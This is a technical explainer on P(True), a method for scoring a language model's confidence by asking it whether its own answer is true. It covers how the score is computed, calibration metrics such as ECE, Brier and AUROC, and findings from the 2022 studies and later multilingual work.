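# P(True): asking a language model whether its own answer is correct

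## What is P(True), and why is it called a hybrid?

P(True) is a confidence score for a language model's answers. The model first proposes an answer to a question. A second prompt then shows the model the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability that the model gives to the reply "True". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). It is still in use. Yeom, Sok and colleagues defined it the same way in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) and computed it more than six million times.

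Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so readers can't easily tell from the text alone whether an answer is correct. With a usable confidence score, a program could accept high-scoring answers and send the rest to a person to check.

### Where the probabilities come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might receive 0.9, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.1. The software then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Most software reports the logarithm of each probability, called the log-probability or "logprob".

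These probabilities come out of several stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets it out, training maximises the sum, over all positions t, of

log P(token t | all earlier tokens).

Suppose a context continues with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. A model that gives "yes" probability p and "no" probability 1 − p has an average log score of 0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.7. Pretraining therefore pushes token probabilities towards real frequencies, at least for text like the training text. Kadavath and colleagues built on this property when they asked their models about correctness.

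Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer people. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a law on internet gambling.

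The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on curated pairs of instructions and responses, still by predicting tokens, and learns the format of question and reply. In preference tuning, which follows, people or a reward model standing in for them judge the model's outputs, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this through trial and error with a reward model, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. Lambert adds a newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result.

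An instruction-tuned model, the chat version that a company releases, has usually been through both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. Its token probabilities still lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. But preference tuning rewards outputs that people like, and this goal does not require that events assigned a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time.

### Three confidences for one answer

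Suppose we ask a model "Who was the third president of the United States?" and it correctly answers "Thomas Jefferson". We can assign a confidence to this answer in three ways. The numbers in this example are invented.

The answer likelihood is the probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens, given the question. If the model gives "Thomas" a probability of 0.60 and then gives "Jefferson" 0.95, the likelihood of the whole answer is 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. The model produces these probabilities as it writes the answer, without being asked about its confidence. The likelihood covers only that exact wording, so some of the remaining 0.43 may have gone to "Jefferson" without the first name, which is equally correct.

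A stated confidence, which researchers often call verbalized confidence, is one that the model writes out. The prompt asks for an answer along with a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure", and the model might write "90%". That number has no fixed connection to the model's token probabilities. The model might have given the token "90" a probability of only 0.4, and the stated confidence would still be 90%.

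P(True) uses a new prompt that contains the question and the proposed answer, "Thomas Jefferson", and asks whether the answer is true or false. If the model assigns a probability of 0.88 to "True" and 0.12 to "False", P(True) is 0.88. The model doesn't have to write its verdict, because the score is available once it has computed the next-token probabilities. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) first compared the three measures, calling them answer logit, verbalized probability and indirect logit.

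| | Answer likelihood | Stated confidence | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the prompt ask about confidence or correctness? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Source of the number | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | Text that the model writes | Probability of the token "True" |
| Access needed | Token probabilities | Text only | Token probabilities |
| Extra work | None | A few more tokens | A second prompt |

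P(True) is a hybrid because it requires asking the model a question in words, like a stated confidence, but comes from token probabilities, like the answer likelihood. It can therefore take any value between 0 and 1, including values that a model would hardly ever write, such as 0.8317.

Researchers classify P(True) in different ways. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) sorts confidence methods into families and cites Kadavath and colleagues under both probability-based methods and self-evaluation. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) treats P(True) as the foundation of verbalized uncertainty, whereas Yeom and colleagues list verbalized confidence among the alternatives to P(True). A general claim that "verbalized confidence" beats "token probabilities", or the reverse, may therefore include P(True)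 on either side, so it helps to check which score the experimenters computed.

As a hybrid, P(True) has a weakness from each of the two methods it combines. Because a prompt elicits it, the score can change when the prompt changes and the answer does not. Yeom and colleagues kept each answer fixed and translated only the instruction to give a verdict, using six languages in all. This changed the average gap between confidence and accuracy by up to 0.04. P(True) also relies on token probabilities, and Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities at the first token of a reply do not always match the reply the model goes on to write.

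P(True) and the confidence a model states can differ on the same answer, so P(True) is not just a finer measure of stated confidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) measured both scores through the same conversations, in which a later turn repeated the question, agreed with the answer or contradicted it. P(True) responded mainly to contradiction and hardly changed after repetition or agreement. Stated confidence changed mostly in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it tracked the length of the conversation more than the evidence.

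### Who can compute it

Stated confidence works with any model that returns text, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the model produces it in the same generation as the answer. P(True) and the answer likelihood require token probabilities. Anyone can read these from an open-weight model, whose parameters can be downloaded. For a closed model, researchers can use only the probabilities that the company's programming interface (API) returns.

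AI companies now return fewer token log-probabilities than they used to. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) compiles the record for the main closed models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned log-probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position. GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 20, but Google dropped the feature starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Anthropic has never offered log-probabilities for Claude. Five candidates would usually be enough for P(True), which needs only the probabilities of its two labels, but models that return no log-probabilities don't provide even those.

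Several of the newest models also don't expose log-probabilities. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove the request for log-probabilities unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". The smaller GPT-6 Luna has that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so outsiders cannot read a P(True) from either of those two. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked whether the absence was a bug and was told that it is intended for all 3.X models. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) reports that seven of the nine models it compared did not expose log-probabilities.

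Researchers studying P(True) have therefore settled on open-weight models, often small ones. Yeom and colleagues, for example, studied ten models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Few people outside the companies that build the strongest closed models of 2026 can measure how P(True) behaves in them.

### Measuring whether a confidence score is any good

A score can be judged on its calibration and its discrimination. If scores are well calibrated, 80% of the answers that receive 0.8 are right. Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. Someone who wants to take 0.8 at face value, say to decide whether the risk of a mistake is acceptable, needs calibration. Discrimination is enough for picking out the most doubtful tenth of a batch of answers.

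Suppose that a model has answered four questions and that only the third answer is wrong.

| Answer | P(True) | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | right (1) | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.8 | right (1) | 0.04 |
| Third | 0.7 | wrong (0) | 0.49 |
| Fourth | 0.6 | right (1) | 0.16 |

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

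ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|.

With all four answers in a single bin, the mean confidence is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.75. Three of four answers are right, so the accuracy is also 0.75, and the ECE is 0.

That result depends on the bins. If the two higher scores go into one bin and the two lower scores into another, the upper bin has a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 1, while the lower bin has a mean confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.5. Both gaps are 0.15, so the ECE is also 0.15, even though no score has changed. Real studies use more bins and many more answers, but their binning methods differ. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while Yeom and colleagues used fifteen bins of equal width. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore mean little.

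The Brier score is the mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it requires no bins. In this example it is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.49 + 0.16) / 4 = 0.175, and most of the total comes from the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.7. Lower is better, and a confidence of 0.5 for every answer always gives 0.25. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

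The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Two of the three right answers (0.9 and 0.8) score above the wrong answer (0.7), and the third (0.6) scores below it, so the AUROC is 2/3. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

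If we replace the four scores with a constant 0.75, all the answers fall into the same bin, however finely we divide the scale. Confidence equals accuracy in that bin, so the ECE is exactly 0. But the score no longer distinguishes the wrong answer from the right ones, because every pair is a tie, and the AUROC is 0.5. The opposite failure is also possible. If the right answers get 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 and the wrong one gets 0.1, the scores rank the answers perfectly but are poorly calibrated.

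| Scores for the four answers, in order | One-bin ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.67 |
| 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.5 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 1 |

The scores in the last row rank the answers perfectly but are far too low. A correction that raised them without changing their order could fix the calibration and leave the AUROC at 1. No such correction could make the constant score separate right answers from wrong ones, because it gives every answer the same value. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

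The constant score is also a useful yardstick for the Brier score. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, work out the general case. If a model has accuracy a and gives every answer the confidence q, then

ECE = |a − q| and Brier score = a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q².

Setting q equal to a gives an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of a(1 − a). At an accuracy of 0.75 that Brier score is 0.1875, so the original four scores, at 0.175, do only slightly better than no discrimination at all. At an accuracy of 0.05, the constant score gets a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks excellent but isn't evidence of good judgement by the model. Kadavath and colleagues had this problem with their smaller models on programming problems, where nearly all the proposed solutions were wrong and a low Brier score was therefore easy to get.

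The same formulas complicate comparisons between models. If two models give every answer a confidence of 0.95, but one has an accuracy of 0.9 and the other 0.6, their ECEs are 0.05 and 0.35, even though both assign confidence in the same way. Yang and colleagues found this effect in real data, where differences in accuracy and differences in ECE had a correlation of −0.67 over 40 averaged comparisons. When they compared models at matched accuracy, the model that had looked better calibrated was often worse calibrated, for both P(True) and stated confidence.

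Calibration and discrimination don't always improve together in real experiments either. Yeom and colleagues had models answer some questions in the language of the question and others in a different language. On two of their three sets of questions, matching the languages raised the AUROC of P(True) in nearly every model, but it did not improve calibration on those two sets.

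## How is P(True) computed?

Computing P(True) takes two runs of the same model, one to answer the question and one to judge the answer. Researchers differ in how they carry out each run and in the formula that turns the token probabilities into one number.

In the first run, Kadavath and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1, drawing each token at random according to the model's own probabilities, whereas Yeom and colleagues always took the most probable token. Sampling produces unlikely answers more often, so the two methods produce different mixes of answers to evaluate.

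### The verification prompt

With the Jefferson example filled in, the 2022 template looks like this:

```
Question: Who was the third president of the United States?
Proposed Answer: Thomas Jefferson
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The prompt ends just before the verdict, and P(True) is the probability that the model continues with option (A). Some tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, split "(A)" into a bracket and a letter. Both possible replies then start with the same bracket, so the software has to compare the probabilities of the letters that follow it.

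Kadavath and colleagues got better calibration when they put solved examples from the same task before this text. Their alternative prompt, for use without examples from the same task, contained six fixed examples on arithmetic, trivia and filling in blanks, three with the verdict (A) and three with (B). It was the first prompt they tried, and they did not optimise it.

Researchers who study instruction-tuned models usually give instructions instead of examples. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, 2025) kept the lettered template and added an instruction to output only A or B. Yeom and colleagues dropped the letters and asked for "True" or "False". Smith and Ferrie (*Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, 2026) asked the model about its own previous answer in the same conversation, whereas the 2022 template does not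 indicate who wrote the proposed answer. They also added a warning: "Be critical of your answer; it may be incorrect."

Instruction-tuned models are also trained to take input in a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) leaves out these markers and has the models continue plain text. This choice can affect the score. In *Truth in Contrast* (2026), which tests ways of telling factual claims from false ones, chat templates and training after pretraining consistently reduced discrimination, more for P(True) than for the likelihood-based score the paper proposes. The effects on calibration were mixed.

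### From token probabilities to one number

Suppose the prompt asks for "True" or "False" and the model assigns these probabilities to the next token: "True" 0.52, "true" 0.08, "False" 0.18, "false" 0.02, and all other tokens together 0.20. Capitalised and lower-case spellings are separate tokens, and many vocabularies also include a version of each with a leading space.

| Read-out | Formula | Result |
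|---|---|---|
| Raw | p("True") | 0.52 |
| Normalised | p("True") / (p("True") + p("False")) | 0.52 / 0.70 ≈ 0.74 |
| Summed and normalised | sum over "True" spellings / sum over all spellings of both labels | 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 |
| Largest variant | σ(largest "True" logit − largest "False" logit) | 0.52 / 0.70 ≈ 0.74 |

Tao and colleagues used the raw probability without normalising it, because the other tokens had negligible probabilities in their data. Their printed formula, exp(−log p), has a stray minus sign and would turn 0.52 into 1.92. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, divided the raw probability by the total for the two labels, as in the second row.

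*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the common spellings of each label. If a tokenizer has no usable token for "True" or "False", the program uses "1" and "0" instead. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* uses five spellings of each label and drops any that the tokenizer splits into multiple tokens.

The last row comes from Yeom and colleagues. A logit is the number from which the model computes a token's probability: a token with logit ℓ gets e^ℓ divided by the sum of e^ℓ over the whole vocabulary. That sum cancels when we compare two tokens t and f, so

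σ(ℓt − ℓf) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓt − ℓf)) = p(t) / (p(t) + p(f)).

The formula therefore normalises over only the most probable spelling of each label. In this example those are the capitalised spellings, so the second and fourth rows match.

Summing the variants and taking the largest one give similar scores here, but the choice can move the score across 0.5. If "True" and "true" each have probability 0.30 and "False" has 0.40, summing gives 0.60, while taking the largest variant gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40) ≈ 0.43.

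A different weakness of the raw score is that it can fall even when the balance between "True" and "False" stays the same. It equals the normalised score multiplied by the total probability of the two labels (0.74 × 0.70 in the example), so it falls if the model becomes more likely to open its reply with some other word. Halving all four label probabilities would lower the raw score from 0.52 to 0.26 and leave the other three results unchanged.

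The model judges each answer in a separate run, so the scores of different answers to one question need not add up to 1, even though each score is normalised over the two labels. Matta and colleagues had a model answer 1,500 factual questions 16 times each and added up P(True) over the distinct answers to each question. Exactly one of these answers should be correct, so the scores ought to sum to 1. On average the sum was off by 4.1, which can happen only if the model often gave high scores to several incompatible answers.

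### Letters, words and biased labels

Kadavath and colleagues chose lettered options partly because each option is then a single token. Their models were less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when they had to write out the text of an option. "True" and "False" are usually single tokens too. Yeom and colleagues checked this in all ten of their tokenizers.

Other labels can be split into several tokens. The Llama tokenizer in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) splits SUPPORTS into "S", "UPPORT" and "S", and REFUTES into "REF" and "UTES". The probability of a whole label is then the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each given the pieces before it. In rare cases, the label with the most probable first piece was not the most probable label overall.

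Tokenizers can also split translated labels into several tokens. Yeom and colleagues found that for French, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, at least eight of the ten tokenizers split at least one of the two translated labels. In French, reading only the first token would have meant scoring a single letter for nine tokenizers, so they kept the English labels in every language.

*TOPReward* (2026) compared label words by having a model judge from video whether a robot had completed its task. The probability of "True" separated successes from failures more widely and consistently than the probability of any other label tested, including "Yes". This result may not hold for judging written answers.

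A model may also favor one label regardless of the answer. In the simplest case, this bias adds a constant b to the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), of every answer. If b is 1, a P(True) that should be 0.50 becomes 0.73, and one that should be 0.80 becomes 0.92. The order of the answers does not change, so the AUROC stays the same, but calibration gets worse. A bias that varies from question to question would also damage the ranking.

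*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes evidence that language models don't share survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. Braun (2025) gave language models 37,975 variations of yes/no questions about legal texts, in English, German and Polish, and found a lean towards "No" in English. An earlier test of nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions found that they generally did not share human response biases. Neither test covered models' judgments of their own answers, so they don't show which way P(True) leans. When the options are lettered, a model could also favor a particular letter or position, and Yeom and colleagues note that multiple-choice results are sensitive to both.

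Researchers can measure a model's bias toward one label by giving it an input with no content and recording which label it assigns the higher probability. This requires access to token probabilities. For closed models, *RBCorr* (2026) suggests sampling many replies at a high temperature instead, but warns that the estimate may be less precise.

### Replies that do not begin with a label

All the formulas above assume that the verdict is the first token of the reply. Smith and Ferrie found many cases where it wasn't. They tested whether several large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could together beat the best single model. Each model answered every question and scored its own answer, and the program picked the answer with the highest score. Smith and Ferrie compared 34 scoring methods, including several versions of P(True), over 24 combinations of models and 20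 datasets.

| Version | What the program reads |
|---|---|
| Text only | 1 if the written reply calls the answer correct, otherwise 0 |
| First token | Probability of "True" at the start of the reply |
| Search | Probability of "True" at the last place where the reply contains "true" or "false" |
| All tokens | Average normalised score over all positions where either label is among the 20 most probable tokens |
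| Entropy | Log-odds of the normalised search score times the average spread of the token probabilities in the original answer |

They also tried normalised versions of the first-token and search scores.

One of the models, GLM-4.6V, almost always began its reply with a formatting marker, followed by the verdict. "True" was still among the 20 most probable first tokens, but its probability was tiny and had little to do with the answer. On one question that GLM answered correctly, its verdict was "True", with a first-token score of 0.1% and a search score of 99.7%. On another that it answered incorrectly, its verdict was again "True", with scores of 2.6% and 98.9%. The search score reflects the verdict GLM actually wrote, including its overconfidence.

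The faulty reading sometimes improved the results. The table shows percentage accuracy on MMMU, a set of questions about images from many academic fields, for GLM combined with two versions of another model, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Partner of GLM | GLM alone | Partner alone | Chosen by first-token P(True) | Chosen by search P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, instruct version | 62.5 | 72.3 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
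| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking version | 62.5 | 67.7 | 62.4 | 70.7 |

In the first row, the program nearly always chose Qwen, the better model, because GLM's scores were near zero. The thinking version of Qwen writes out its reasoning before the verdict, so its reply does not begin with "True" or "False" either. With that version, the first-token method did no better than GLM alone, while the search method beat both models.

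The first-token version performed best overall, but Smith and Ferrie call its lead spurious because of GLM and consider the search version the best. No method was reliable everywhere. Even the leading methods came first, or within 0.5% of first, in only about 30% of experiments. The text-only version did not perform very well.

Normalisation made P(True) worse in these tests, possibly partly because of GLM. If GLM's first-token probabilities are 0.004 for "True" and 0.0002 for "False", the raw score is near zero but the normalised score is 0.95, so its overconfident answers can again outscore those of other models. The result is thus weak evidence against normalising when only one model is involved.

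The search version also measures something slightly different, because it reads the probability after the model has written the start of its reply. For a reasoning model, that start includes an argument about whether the answer is correct, and the score depends on the conclusion the model reached.

Yeom and colleagues show that a first-token reading can be misleading when the model is set to reason before answering. They read P(True) for 34,560 answers by Qwen3-8B, once with thinking mode off in the chat template and once with it on, and allowed no written reasoning in either case.

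| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Median P(True) | 1.000 | 0.516 |
| ECE | 0.236 | 0.143 |
| Brier score | 0.238 | 0.270 |
| AUROC | 0.862 | 0.572 |

With thinking on, the score barely separated right answers from wrong ones, probably because the model would normally start a reasoning block at that point, so the small probabilities of "True" and "False" carry little information. The ECE still improved, because scores near 0.5 happened to be close to the model's accuracy of 0.502. Choosing a setup by ECE alone would therefore have favored the faulty one.

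### Missing probabilities and missing answers

If an interface lists only the 20 most probable tokens and a label is not among them, the label's probability is at most 1/21, or about 0.05, because each listed token is at least as probable as the label. With five tokens, the limit is 1/6, or about 0.17.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps only the relevant tokens in such lists and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. This works well when the labels hold most of the probability. But if "True" appears with probability 0.004 and "False" is missing, rescaling gives a P(True) of 1. Smith and Ferrie's rule for this case is to use the probability of "True" without rescaling, which gives 0.004. A program should therefore record the labels' total probability before rescaling and treat a very low total as a failed measurement.

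If the interface returns no probabilities, researchers can ask for the verdict many times and use the fraction of "True" replies as the score. Ten replies allow only eleven possible scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so for a true value of 0.75 it is about 0.14 with ten replies and 0.04 with a hundred. The temperature has to be 1, because lower values make the more probable verdict appear too often. At 0.5, replies that should be "True" 75% of the time are "True" 90% of the time, and at 0 the model always gives the more probable verdict.

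Estimating P(True) by counting "True" replies in a small sample does the most harm near 0 and 1, where the coarse steps hide differences between answers. An answer with a P(True) of 0.95 gets ten "True" replies out of ten about 60% of the time, which ties it with an answer at 0.999. Matta and colleagues found that P(True) took extreme values for nearly all answers in their main experiment, so many distinctions would be lost. Tao and colleagues avoided the problem by computing P(True) only for open models.

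Some answers never receive a usable score or a clear mark for correctness. Matta and colleagues excluded answers in which the model refused or ran out of tokens, so their results apply only to questions the model finished answering. Tao and colleagues excluded refusals when computing ECE but counted them as zero confidence when computing AUROC. Under that rule, a model that refuses many questions can get a higher AUROC without getting better at judging the answers it gives.

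Token limits can remove a large share of the data. Yeom and colleagues first ran Qwen3-8B in its default thinking mode with a limit of 256 tokens, and two-thirds of its answers reached the limit before the reasoning was finished. They then generated all its answers again with thinking off.

### Three languages in one measurement

In a P(True) measurement, the question, the requested answer and the verification prompt can each be in a different language. Most multilingual studies change all three languages together, but Yeom and colleagues varied them separately, using English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi.

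The experiment used 960 questions from each of three sources. LSQA covers the history, geography, culture and celebrities associated with each language, MMMLU contains professionally translated multiple-choice exam questions, and TriviaQA contains trivia questions. Each model answered every question in all 36 combinations of six question languages and six answer languages, then judged each of its answers under verification prompts in all six languages.

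| Average over all models and languages | LSQA | MMMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.511 | 0.523 | 0.316 |
| AUROC | 0.799 | 0.691 | 0.822 |
| ECE | 0.270 | 0.369 | 0.287 |
| Brier score | 0.274 | 0.377 | 0.287 |
| Brier score of a constant equal to the accuracy | 0.250 | 0.249 | 0.216 |

The last row gives the Brier score for always predicting the average accuracy a, which is a(1 − a). P(True) ranked answers fairly well on LSQA and TriviaQA, but its Brier score was worse than this constant prediction's on all three sets. Its values were so poorly calibrated as probabilities that the error outweighed the benefit of the ranking.

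French verification prompts gave the lowest ECE on all three sets, and Korean or Chinese ones the highest. The AUROC differed by at most 0.02 between prompt languages. P(True) for a single answer can vary much more than these averages suggest. When asked in English for the date of the Great Fire of London, one model answered correctly in French. Its P(True) was 1.00 under English and French prompts, 0.18 under Korean, 0.03 under Japanese, 0.0001 under Chinese and 0.00000003 under Hindi. This was the most extreme of 109 comparable answers that people had checked, so the score usually moves less.

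The prompt language can also change which model looks better calibrated. Switching only the prompt from English to the other languages reversed the ECE ranking of six of the 45 model pairs, and Llama-3.2-3B fell from second place to ninth. The labels stayed in English throughout, and Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that mixing languages in this way may have contributed to the effect.

The other two languages, those of the question and the requested answer, mainly affected accuracy. On MMMLU, accuracy was 0.198 higher for English questions than for Hindi ones, although errors in the translated questions probably account for some of the gap. The requested answer language made a difference of only 0.026. On TriviaQA, asking in English raised accuracy by 0.213 when the requested answer was also in English and by 0.117 when it was not. Only 61.4% of a checked sample of answers were in the requested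 language.

Every calibration figure also depends on how answers are graded. Yeom and colleagues first used another language model as the judge, then compared its grades with those of human reviewers. On a sample of MMMLU answers, the judge accepted 66.0% and the reviewers 37.9%. Yeom and colleagues then switched to comparing the chosen option letter with the correct one. With the judge's grades, the gap between English and Hindi questions would have been 0.038 instead of 0.198.

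## What did the first experiments on large pretrained models find?

Two groups ran the first experiments on P(True) in 2022. Lin and colleagues trained a model to predict whether its own answers were right. Kadavath and colleagues used prompts to test how well base models could do this without training. The models in both papers were far weaker than those of 2026, but researchers have since repeated several of the tests on newer models.

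### Training GPT-3 to judge its own arithmetic

Lin and colleagues had OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 answer arithmetic questions and kept these answers fixed for the rest of the experiment. They added the words "True/false:" after each answer and trained GPT-3 to continue with "True" if the answer was right and "False" if it was wrong. The resulting probability of "True", which they call the indirect logit, is P(True) from a model trained to judge its answers.

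The training set, Add-subtract, contained about 10,000 questions on addition, subtraction, rounding and number sequences. Of the two test sets, Multiply-divide had harder questions, such as finding a remainder, and Multi-answer had questions with many correct answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100". GPT-3's median accuracy across question types was 65% on Multi-answer, compared with 21% on the training set. A model that had only learned that its answers are usually wrong would therefore do badly on Multi-answer.

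The table compares this score with the answer likelihood, which needed no training, and with a stated confidence that GPT-3 was trained to write using the same questions. The last row uses one constant probability, chosen to score best on the training set. All numbers are percentages. The squared error is the Brier score, and the calibration error is an ECE with equal numbers of answers in each bin.

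| | Multi-answer: squared error | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: squared error | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), trained | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Answer likelihood | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Stated confidence, trained | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Constant | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

On Multiply-divide, P(True) had the lowest calibration error and the second-lowest squared error. On Multi-answer, its probabilities were far too low, and its calibration error was higher than that of the constant baseline.

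From the constant's scores, the earlier formulas give a constant of about 0.26 and an average accuracy of about 18% on Multiply-divide and 58% on Multi-answer. Someone who knew these accuracies in advance could have picked a better constant for each set, with squared errors of 14.6 and 24.4. P(True)'s error was below 14.6 on Multiply-divide but well above 24.4 on Multi-answer. So it had learned something about which multiplications and divisions GPT-3 got wrong, but its overall confidence still reflected the difficult questions in training.

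Lin and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model on surface features of each question: the number of digits, the operation and the number format. Its squared error on Multiply-divide was 17.7, higher than P(True)'s, so P(True) must have used more than these features on that task. On Multi-answer, the simple model did better than P(True), with a squared error of 29.7.

Swapping the sets supports this reading. When GPT-3 was trained on Multiply-divide, where it was right even less often, the squared error of P(True) on Multi-answer rose to 43.9 and its calibration error to 49.9, the worst results of any method. Lin and colleagues suspect overfitting. Their rule for when to stop training worked for stated confidence but not for P(True), so the comparison is not quite even.

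### From multiple choice to "True" or "False"

Kadavath and colleagues studied four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They used no preference-tuned models, apart from one quick test of an RLHF model. They first tested whether the models are calibrated when choosing between answers written by someone else, which is a simpler question than self-evaluation.

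The experiments used multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability the model gave each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on BIG Bench, a large collection of tests by many research groups, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and also when the prompt included five solved examples. It was good even on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that were hard for the models. Accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated across the BIG Bench tasks.

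The prompt has to list the options before the model answers. Otherwise the model splits its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Jefferson" and "Thomas Jefferson".

But choosing from a list requires only a comparison. If a model rates one of two options as three times as likely as the other, it gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, even if it would rate both as unlikely on their own. To test whether the models could judge an option on its own merits, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the 52B model chose the new option too rarely, and twenty solved examples did not fix this. The replacement makes some questions ambiguous, but the researchers thought it sensible for the vast majority of MMLU questions, so flawed questions are unlikely to explain the whole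 drop.

They next tried the True/False prompt that has since become standard. They took the correct option and one random wrong option from each multiple-choice question and asked the model about each separately, so half the proposed answers were right. The 52B model was well calibrated on these questions, except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

Later models have not always done as well on statements written by others. *Truth in Contrast* tested base and tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters on true and false statements in eight languages. In English, the normalised P(True) had an AUROC of 0.74, but its ECE was 0.24 and its Brier score was 0.266, slightly worse than always predicting 0.5. The good calibration found in 2022 therefore depended on the model, the prompt or the questions, and other models won't necessarily be well calibrated when asked "True or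 false?".

### Models judging their own answers

With a working True/False format, Kadavath and colleagues could turn to answers that the models had produced themselves. They used five main tasks:

- TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions
- Lambada, which asks for a missing word in a passage
- arithmetic problems
- GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, for which the model wrote out a full solution
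- HumanEval, a set of programming problems, for which software tests decide whether the code works.

The researchers expected a model to have more trouble judging its own answers than judging human-written options. A random wrong option may be obviously wrong, but a model's own mistakes are answers it gave a high enough probability to generate. For example, a model that gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.4 will produce it in 40% of samples, so the answers it has to judge include many of its high-probability errors.

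The first results came from the fixed prompt with its six examples, in runs that the paper calls zero-shot. The 52B model's P(True) values clearly separated right answers from wrong ones, but they were poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. In arithmetic, almost every answer scored above 0.5, including the wrong ones, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected almost nothing. A higher cut-off could have removed many mistakes.

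Twenty examples from the task itself made P(True) reasonably well calibrated. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and improved the AUROC only a little. This would be expected if the model mainly learns from the examples how often answers to such questions are right. When one answer in ten is right, twenty random examples contain about two marked "True", and the model can lower all its scores to match.

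In the published comparison, the runs with twenty examples also gave the model five of its own sampled answers to each question, so their low Brier scores do not come from the examples alone. On GSM8k and HumanEval, selecting answers with a P(True) above 0.5 seemed to work better with the fixed prompt than with the twenty examples. The researchers suggest this may be because the answers in these tasks are long.

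Kadavath and colleagues drew the few-shot examples at random from the test sets, so their few-shot results show how P(True) performs when someone has already marked answers to very similar questions. The fixed-prompt results are closer to what a user without such answers would get, though more work on the prompt might have improved those results.

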